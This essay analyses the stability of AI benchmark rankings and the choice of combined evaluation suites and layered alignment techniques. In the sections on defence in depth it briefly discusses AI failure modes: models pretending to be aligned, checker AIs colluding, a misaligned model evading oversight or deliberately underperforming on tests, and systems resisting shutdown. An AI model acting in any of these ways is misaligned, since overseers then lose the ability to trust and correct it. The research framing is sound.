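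Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, ran the same test on a benchmark of 800 financial tasks. They scored 13 models on nine metrics, such as whether a model called the right data tools and whether its answer was correct, and averaged the scores. They then left out each metric in turn and compared the new ranking with the original using Kendall's correlation. The lowest correlation was 0.974, which means that one of the 78 pairs of models changed places (1 − 2/78). Five of the nine omissions left the ranking unchanged, and the top three models stayed the same throughout.

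That is a good result, but the test was fairly mild. Each metric has only a ninth of the weight, and one AI judge scored six of the nine, so dropping one of those leaves five similar ones. Replacing the judge with a model from another company changed the order of two pairs, more than dropping any metric did. The weakest model, Qwen-3.5-9B, had perfect scores on both efficiency metrics, mostly because it hardly used the tools. Since both metrics have this flaw, it makes sense to drop them together. On the published scores, that too changes the order of only one pair, so the ranking depends little on them.

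### Sweeping one weight

Dropping a criterion tests only a weight of zero. A sweep raises one weight from 0 to 100 per cent while the others share the rest equally. HellaSwag leads AILuminate by 8 points on comprehensiveness and trails it by an average of 42.25 on the other four dimensions. If comprehensiveness has weight w, AILuminate's lead is

42.25 × (1 − w) − 8w,

which stays positive until w reaches about 84 per cent. WinoGrande passes AILuminate only if consistency has more than about 86 per cent. No weight on any of the other three dimensions costs AILuminate first place.

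Sweeps also clarify second place. Giving longevity only about 0.5 per cent of the weight puts ARC-AGI-Private ahead of WinoGrande, so the two tie only for people who don't care about longevity at all. But WinoGrande takes the lead if consistency has more than about 43 per cent, a weight someone might reasonably choose.

*LivingArena* (2026), in which AI models write questions for one another, ranks the models under five weightings, from counting only the answers to counting only the questions. GPT-5.5 came first under all five. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview came second when only answers counted, but fell to fifth once questions had a quarter of the weight.

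A sweep can miss combinations of weights because it always divides the remaining weight equally. If only comprehensiveness and consistency count, HellaSwag passes AILuminate when comprehensiveness has 62 per cent of the weight, compared with 84 per cent in the sweep. WinoGrande passes it with 64 per cent on consistency if the rest goes to correctness. These are the lowest such weights for any rival, so AILuminate comes first whenever no dimension has more than 60 per cent.

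### Sampling all the weights

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) tests all the weights at once. Decision researchers developed it in the late 1990s for cases where people's preferences are uncertain or unknown. Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026) describe how it works in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*.

1. Draw a random set of weights that add up to 1.
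2. Rank the options with those weights.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. For each option, count how often it takes each place. These shares are its rank acceptability indices.
5. Average the weights that put an option first. This central weight vector describes the typical buyer who should choose that option.

A simple case doesn't need a simulation. Suppose that one option trails another by g points on a single criterion and leads it by a₁, a₂ and so on across the others. If every set of weights is equally likely, the share of weightings in which it loses is

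g/(g + a₁) × g/(g + a₂) × …

ARC-AGI-Private trails WinoGrande by 24 points on consistency but leads by 48 on longevity and by 8, 11 and 4 on the other three dimensions. It therefore ranks above WinoGrande in about 85 per cent of weightings (1 − 24/72 × 24/32 × 24/35 × 24/28), but in only 56 per cent if longevity is left out. AILuminate ranks first overall in about 99.8 per cent of weightings, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande come first in most of the rest.

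These percentages come from sampling all weights equally, so a weight of 90 per cent on one dimension counts as much as an even split. Few buyers would consider the two equally plausible, so the percentages should not be read as the probability that a benchmark is the best. The buyer can instead sample only weights they consider reasonable, for example by excluding any above 50 per cent.

The share of possible weightings that preserve a ranking depends on what "equally likely" means. In an example from Chen and Jagadish (2026), *The General Stability of Ranking*, a committee scores three job candidates on aptitude and experience. Candidate A scores 97 and 95, B scores 99 and 89, and C scores 84 and 94. The ranking A, B, C holds whenever aptitude has between 25 and 75 per cent of the weight. That is 50 per cent of the possible weightings if every percentage is equally likely. Chen and Jagadish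 treat each weighting as a direction on a graph and make every angle equally likely, which gives 59 per cent. Small differences between such percentages therefore mean little.

Chen and Jagadish also note that counting exact matches can be too strict. A ranking of 100 universities may almost never recur exactly, even if the only changes are swaps near the bottom. They therefore give partial credit of e^(−d) to a ranking at distance d from the original. The user decides which changes count as large. Suppose the original ranking holds in 20 per cent of weightings, another 60 per cent give rankings at distance 1, and the last 20 per cent give one at distance 5. Its stability is 0.2 + 0.6e⁻¹ + 0.2e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.42. If the 60 per cent were at distance 4, its stability would be 0.21.

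Evaluators can also randomly weight the questions within a single benchmark. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) tried 100,000 random weightings of the questions in several benchmarks. On ANLI, a language-understanding test, the top two models changed places in about half of the weightings. On a set of news summaries, reversals occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 weightings.

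Many papers test only a few alternative weightings, so a ranking may look stable only because those weightings are close to the default. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) ranks 37 language models by how well they imitate survey respondents, using five components. Equal weights gave almost the same ranking as the default weights, with a Spearman correlation of 0.99. Counting only two of the five components lowered the correlation to 0.50.

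### Changing the combining rule

The tests so far all use a weighted average. On BenchRisk, AILuminate also comes first by median and by lowest score. But WinoGrande is second by median, with 65 to ARC-AGI-Private's 62, because the median doesn't depend on how low a benchmark's worst scores are. By lowest score, ARC-AGI-Private is second with 44 and WinoGrande is joint 18th with 4.

*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) tested this on a larger scale. Text-embedding models turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search or group it. The study combined published scores using five methods, including the weighted sum and TOPSIS, each with three sets of weights, for 15 combinations in total. The weights in one set were equal, and the other two sets were calculated from the scores by formula. The study covered nine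 kinds of task and analysed five languages in detail.

The researchers also grouped datasets that ranked the models similarly, with correlations above 0.9, and kept one randomly chosen dataset from each group. This keeps near-copies of one dataset from counting several times.

Only one model, llama-embed-nemotron-8b, was among the most consistent in all five languages. The most consistent models were usually in the top ten for six or seven of the nine tasks. When only first places counted, no model was consistent in more than about two tasks.

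Some of the stability was also automatic. For grouping texts in German, Hindi and Spanish, the benchmark has only one dataset per language, so the weights cannot affect the ranking. English has nine datasets for that task, and the rankings there correlated with the public leaderboard at only 0.45 to 0.72. Agreement between 15 methods is therefore more impressive when the datasets disagree.

### Resampling the data

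A ranking can stay the same under every choice of weights and still depend on which questions the designers happened to include. Resampling the questions, as in the bootstrap of the majority rankings, tests for this.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, tested the ranking of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, by repeatedly drawing tasks at random. They drew 268 tasks at a time, with repeats allowed, because the usual method of drawing 500 can fail when models are tied. The two leading models both scored 79.2 per cent. Across 5,000 draws, these two models came first 30.5 and 29.0 per cent of the time, and the third model 26.4 per cent. Thirteen models were too close to the leaders to separate from them. Smaller draws are noisier, so the true order may be somewhat more settled than these results suggest, but it would be a mistake to choose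 among the top three on score alone.

Xu and colleagues also estimated that the leading models' scores were 0.9 points too high. The top-ranked model's score probably reflects luck as well as ability, and the luck won't carry over to new tasks. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

Weights affect how much luck influences the combined score. Suppose a suite averages two benchmarks equally, one with 100 questions and one with 10,000, and a model answers about half the questions in each correctly. The small benchmark contributes about 99 per cent of the average's sampling variance. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) describes this effect on a real leaderboard, where the equal-weight average behaved like its smallest benchmark.

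A harsher test is to look for the few results whose removal would change the ranking. In a ranking based on 57,477 human judgments of which model gave the better answer, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two well-chosen judgments changed the leader. With the second-placed model excluded, changing the leader required removing 38 judgments. Removing two judgments at random would rarely change the leader, so the finding mainly shows that the top two models were nearly tied.

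BenchRisk relies on expert judgments, which can vary, rather than on test questions that could be redrawn. McGregor and colleagues simulated this variation for BBQ, using the disagreements among the five raters. The largest difference between their simulated scores and those of a BBQ author was on intelligibility. A similar check on ARC-AGI-Private and WinoGrande would be more useful for the ranking, since second place depends on those two.

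### What a stable ranking can hide

Reweighting can't correct scores that are wrong. If AILuminate's ties to the BenchRisk team had raised each of its scores by 14 points, ARC-AGI-Private would have the higher mean without that bias. There is no evidence of a bias that large, but AILuminate would still have passed the tests above if there were one. Reweighting also doesn't test the effect of criteria that aren't in the table. BenchRisk doesn't score cost, so every random weighting gives cost a weight of zero.

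How evaluators run a test can matter more than the weights. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) compared 12 models under 26 defensible configurations of the same test, and four of them each came first in at least one configuration. One of those four ranked 11th in the reference configuration.

Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, tried to choose between evaluation setups systematically. They had trained models on different collections of text and wanted to know which collection was best. Under two reasonable setups, the rankings of six Norwegian models differed on 12 of the 15 pairs, and the collection that came first under one setup came last under the other.

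They judged setups on three measures, using 26 small models, saved at several stages of training, and 80 tasks in four languages.

- **Monotonicity:** do scores rise as a model trains for longer?
- **Non-randomness:** how far is the best model above chance, compared with the noise in the scores?
- **Ranking consistency:** do models keep their order from one stage of training to the next?

Qian and colleagues converted each of three measures to a percentile and weighted them equally. For multiple-choice tasks, all three measures favoured the same option (for example, including five worked examples in the prompt) on four of the seven design choices, so changing the weights would not change those four results.

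The weights do matter when choosing how to combine scores from several wordings of a question. Taking the best score did better on non-randomness in 80 per cent of comparisons, while taking the average did better on monotonicity in 58 per cent. But the best of several scores is at least as high as their average even for a model that guesses, so part of the advantage on non-randomness is artificial. Finding this required looking at how the measure works, because varying the weights would have shown only that the choice depends on them.

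Qian and colleagues also acknowledge that a setup can do well on all three measures while testing only a narrow ability. A spelling test could produce steadily rising, clearly non-random and consistent scores, and still be a poor way to choose training text for a medical chatbot.

### Setting the weights before or after the results

An analyst who sees the scores first can choose weights that produce a preferred winner. To put WinoGrande second on BenchRisk, the analyst could give consistency 45 per cent, split the rest equally, and argue that repeatable results matter most. Putting it first is much harder to defend, because the analyst would have to give consistency at least 64 per cent and ignore almost every other criterion except correctness. Chen and Jagadish suggest checking stability for this reason, since a result that holds only in a narrow range of weights may be cherry-picked.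 Such a result may also be honest, because some buyers have unusual priorities.

Fixing the weights in advance is a better safeguard, but sensible weights depend on how much the options differ on each criterion. Whoever sets the weights can see the best and worst score on each criterion without learning which options earned them. That lets them answer swing-weighting questions properly without knowing which option their answers favour. If they change the weights later, they should publish both rankings and the reason for the change.

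When evaluators publish weights in advance, developers can also use them to decide what to optimise. Suppose a suite gives refusal and truthfulness equal weight, and raising a score by ten points costs a developer £10,000 for refusal and £100,000 for truthfulness. The developer will work on refusal first, even if users need truthfulness more.

Benchmark designers have similar incentives under BenchRisk. If WinoGrande's owners gained 50 points for longevity by restricting access, its mean score would rise to 61.2, above ARC-AGI-Private's. Restricting access would be a real improvement, but McGregor and colleagues plan to let designers report their own practices without requiring evidence, so a false report could earn the same points.

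An organiser could keep the weights secret until the results are in, and give a copy to a third party beforehand to show that they haven't changed. The organiser could instead announce a range of weights and rank each option by its lowest total within that range. Developers would then gain less from improving only the easiest criterion. Neither method would give them a reason to improve anything left off the list of criteria.

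## Choosing a combination instead of a single winner

A regulator can require several evaluation suites, and a developer can use several safety techniques on one model. For someone choosing a set, an option's own score matters less than its marginal contribution, which is what it adds to the options already chosen.

Suppose a regulator worries about ten risks and can afford two of three suites, which all cost the same. Suite L tests risks 1 to 6, M tests 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8, and N tests 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. L tests the most risks on its own. But L and M together test eight risks, as do L and N, while M and N test all ten. The best pair is therefore M and N, which leaves out L because together they test everything it does.

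L also dominates both M and N on coverage and cost. Removing dominated options makes sense when buying one suite, but here it would eliminate the best pair.

### Layers that fail together

Engineers in nuclear power and other dangerous industries use several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail, an approach called defence in depth. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply this approach to alignment because they doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

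If ten techniques each fail 10 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The probability is still 10 per cent if they always fail at the same time, in which case nine of the ten add no protection.

Most real cases probably fall between these two. Suppose that one condition, with a probability of 1 per cent, defeats every technique, and that the techniques otherwise fail independently. If each still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, n techniques all fail together with probability

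0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)ⁿ,

where 1/11 is each technique's failure rate when the shared condition is absent. That is 1.8 per cent for two techniques, 1.07 for three and almost exactly 1 for ten, which is about 100 million times the figure for independent failures.

Adding more techniques of the same kind after the third hardly helps, but a less reliable technique of a different kind can help more. If the third technique fails 30 per cent of the time but the shared condition doesn't affect it, all three fail together only 0.55 per cent of the time. Dung and Mai therefore say researchers should often favour techniques with unrelated failures over more reliable ones that fail along with the rest.

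### How independent separate efforts are

Programs written by separate teams can still fail on the same inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write the same anti-missile program without discussing it. In 1984 they ran every program on a million random tests. Even the worst program failed fewer than 1 per cent of them. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently.

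Students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, four of the 27 assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its results. But no more than eight programs ever failed the same test, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time.

Language models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for any safeguard in which one model checks another, because the checker may approve mistakes it would have made itself.

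One way to express the loss is as an effective number of independent opinions. If N forecasts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), copies of the same model had an error correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from three different developers, which would make the three worth about 1.2. Part of that correlation comes from events that nobody could have foreseen, since a surprise makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

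In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) found that much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and some became slightly negative, when they allowed for some questions being harder than others. They add that this adjustment can hide real similarity, because a question that a group of similar models all get wrong looks like a hard one.

Combining two safeguards for defence in depth doesn't stop an attack that both miss, whatever the reason they miss it. The reason still matters when choosing a fix, because a checker from another company won't help against an attack that is hard for every model.

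### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai compared seven safety techniques, looking for failure modes they share. A failure mode is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The seven include debate, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which came up earlier. The other four fit easily into how companies train models today.

- **RLHF** (reinforcement learning from human feedback): the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, in which people judge a model's outputs.
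- **RLAIF:** another AI system does the judging, using principles that people wrote.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find the activity inside a network that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.

They checked each technique against seven conditions.

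1. Developers won't or can't pay the safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance they must accept to make a system safe.
2. AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
3. Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
4. AI systems that should check one another collude instead.
5. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general (emergent misalignment).
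6. Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
7. A model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique is prone to the failure mode.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
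| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The first three techniques require few resources but share five failure modes. Dung and Mai attribute this to the techniques' shared training process and their reliance on feedback, which works only if judging a result is easier than producing it. A company that already uses RLHF and adds the other two would still face all five.

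Representation engineering also requires few extra resources, and only deception and bad generalisation defeat it. None of the first three techniques helps with either problem. Debate looks poor on its own, with five failure modes and a possible sixth, but it is designed to expose deception. If debate and representation engineering work together, only bad generalisation defeats both. Dung and Mai therefore want much more research on fitting debate into ordinary training, with representation engineering as a further layer.

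In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) draw on immunology and cybersecurity to argue for combining methods that work on a model's behaviour with methods that work on its internals.

By the same reasoning, Scientist AI is an even better partner for representation engineering, because it isn't prone to deception or bad generalisation. Its drawback is the safety tax, since it would probably be much less capable than an ordinary model for the foreseeable future. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects could pursue it because they face less commercial pressure. Nobody knows yet whether it can be combined with current training methods.

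### Checking the table

Some of the table's entries don't match the written analysis. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. A later passage supports the written analysis, because it lists only debate and Scientist AI as safe from early deception. If the written analysis is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and adding it to representation engineering would no longer help with deception.

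They also write in one passage that representation engineering is prone to deception "but not to the others", although their table marks it as prone to bad generalisation too. The table is probably right. In their detailed analysis, they warn that training a model on its internals may teach it to deceive more effectively, and call this a key failure mode. Debate and representation engineering therefore do share a weakness.

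The safety tax adds up across techniques, whereas in the other six columns one working technique is enough, for example to withstand collusion. Suppose a developer will accept a 15 per cent increase in costs, representation engineering adds 2 per cent and debate adds 20. The pair would add 22 per cent, so the developer would probably drop debate and lose the protection against deception. Debate's actual safety tax therefore matters, but it is listed as "unclear". Debate needs several AI agents, long exchanges and a human judge, though AI judges trained to stand in for people might make it cheaper.

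The table also shows only one condition at a time. Deception defeats representation engineering and collusion defeats debate, so the pair fails if both happen at once. If each has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of both is 1 per cent if they are independent and 10 per cent if they always occur together. A model that hides its aims may well be willing to collude, so the chance of both could be closer to 10 per cent.

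A powerful enough AI could defeat many safeguards at once. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) acknowledges this but argues that the AI wouldn't know exactly which safeguards people had in place. That seems less reassuring for published techniques, since models can learn about them from training data.

A "no" can also mean only that a failure mode doesn't apply to a technique. RLHF is safe from collusion only because it involves no second AI, and collusion is similarly irrelevant to representation engineering. If two debaters collude, representation engineering must keep the system safe by itself, and the table doesn't show whether it can. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and give no probabilities, so the table is better for finding shared weaknesses than for estimating risk. Dung told the journalism website Foom that there had been little systematic thinking about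 what defence in depth means for AI.

### Choosing tests on a budget

For evaluation suites, a simple method called greedy selection is to pick the test that adds the most new coverage per pound, recalculate, and repeat. Suppose a buyer has £9,000 and a list of eleven risks. The last three columns show how many new risks each test adds per £1,000.

| Test | Risks tested | Cost | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
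|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1 to 8 | £8,000 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| Chat | 1 to 5 | £2,000 | **2.50** | bought | bought |
| Forum | 1 to 4 | £2,000 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Agent | 6 to 9 | £4,000 | 1.00 | **1.00** | bought |
| Lab | 10 and 11 | £3,000 | 0.67 | 0.67 | **0.67** |

The buyer gets Chat, Agent and Lab, which cover all eleven risks for £9,000. Someone who ranked the tests once, by their value in the first round, would buy Chat, Forum and Agent. That set covers nine risks, and the £2,000 spent on Forum covers none that Chat and Agent miss. Wide covers eight risks, the most of any single test, but it would use nearly the whole budget.

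Greedy selection can miss the best set. With suites L, M and N, it would take L first and cover eight risks instead of ten. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) explains that when all tests cost the same, greedy selection always reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible coverage. This guarantee requires that the amount a test adds never increases as the set grows, which is true when coverage is measured by counting risks.

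When costs differ, greedy selection can do much worse. Suppose the budget is £10,000, one test covers a single risk for £100, and another covers 50 risks for £10,000. The small test covers more risks per pound, but buying it makes the large one unaffordable. Choosing the better of the greedy set and the best single test within the budget guarantees about 32 per cent of the best possible coverage. Smola found that, on real data, greedy selection came much closer to the best set.

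Smola applied the method without a list of risks, counting a benchmark as covered to the extent that its scores correlate with those of a chosen one. The largest dataset had results for 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Five chosen subjects predicted 92 per cent of the variation in the others, while five random ones predicted 89 per cent, so careful selection made little difference. It mattered much more when only 1 per cent of the questions could be used. A selection that took account of the number of questions in each subject then predicted 84 per cent of the variation, compared with 71 per cent for a random selection and 37 per cent for one that ignored the number of questions. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, reports similar redundancy on a different measure, with seven of twelve benchmarks providing 90 per cent of the coverage.

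This version of coverage could be dangerous for a safety suite. It first selects tests that can stand in for many others, so a test unlike any other is selected late. A test for help with nerve agents might be one of these. Smola also found that when a whole group of benchmarks was left out of the selection process, the selected benchmarks predicted results on that group no better than randomly chosen ones did. Smola recommends starting with any mandatory benchmarks and running the full suite from time to time, partly because developers may train their models to do well on the few selected tests.

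### When a second test of the same risk is worth buying

A redundant test adds no coverage but can catch the first test's mistakes. Suppose a test misses a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time. With a second, independent test, both miss it 4 per cent of the time. But if the two share a blind spot that accounts for 15 of those 20 percentage points, both still miss it about 15 per cent of the time. A second test with the same prompts and judge therefore helps much less than one that differs in both. A test that looks redundant may not be, because two tests with the same label may measure different things, as the earlier comparisons of safety suites showed.

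The money could instead pay for a test of a new risk. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of posing each of two risks. A second, independent test of the first risk cuts the share of problems missed from 20 to 4 per cent, which raises the overall chance of catching a problem by 1.6 percentage points. A first test of the second risk raises it by 8 points. The second test of the first risk is then the better choice only if that risk is more than five times as serious as the other, or 17 times if both of its tests have that blind spot. More tests also mean more false alarms. If two independent tests each wrongly fail 5 per cent of safe models, and a model must pass both, nearly 10 per cent of safe models fail.

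Redundant tests are more useful when somebody is optimising for the score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten problems, such as sycophancy and deception. For each problem, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept another hidden. For jailbreaks, the benchmarks used three kinds of attack. The best methods also improved scores on the hidden benchmarks, but when agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. A suite with a single test for each risk would have the widest coverage for a given budget, but it might be the easiest to game.

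### The case for concentrating on one agenda

Dividing money between unfinished agendas is different from combining finished techniques, because an agenda may need a large team, expensive computing or years of work before it produces anything useful. Suppose two agendas each have a 40 per cent chance of success with a funder's whole budget. If each has only a 10 per cent chance with half the budget, splitting the money gives a 19 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, so the funder should back just one. If each has a 30 per cent chance with half the budget, splitting gives 51 per cent and is the better choice. Both figures are correct only if the agendas succeed or fail independently. If they always succeed or fail together, splitting in the second case gives only 30 per cent, and the funder should again back just one.

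*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* contrasts Google DeepMind's range of research areas with OpenAI's focus on automating alignment research. Google DeepMind regards automation as a way to speed up the research, not as the main aim. Focusing on automation could still lead to a varied set of techniques later if the automated researchers work on many of them, but the plan is riskier if those researchers all share a flaw. Concentrating research also doesn't rule out layered safeguards, and OpenAI lists defence in depth among its safety principles.

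RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalisation and representation engineering can all be part of the same training process. Debate and iterated amplification are harder to combine with them because they assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment together, whereas today's models acquire most of their abilities first. A developer that can afford only one large training run may have to choose between these approaches. Adding a technique can also make things worse. In the hallucination example from Jha and colleagues, the added competence could help a misaligned model evade oversight or deliberately underperform in tests.

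Skilled researchers are also scarce, and a team spread over five agendas may understand none of them well. Automation could ease this shortage for some problems. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while each AI agent cost about $4 an hour in model use. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people proposed ideas. However, the agents had an advantage because they could try about 150 methods per problem, while the people couldn't revise theirs.

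The same experiment offers a little support for concentration, because agents that explored a wider range of ideas didn't get better results. But all the ideas were for a problem that benchmarks could already measure. A funder choosing between debate and Scientist AI has no such benchmark to show early on which agenda is working, and so could keep funding the wrong one for much longer.

A funder who concentrates spending can still keep other methods in reserve, as Dung and Mai suggest. For example, some researchers are working on agents designed not to resist being shut down. If current training methods produced systems that do resist, developers would benefit from having an alternative ready. Each method in reserve would need enough money to keep a few people working on it, since nobody can switch quickly to a method that has only been proposed.
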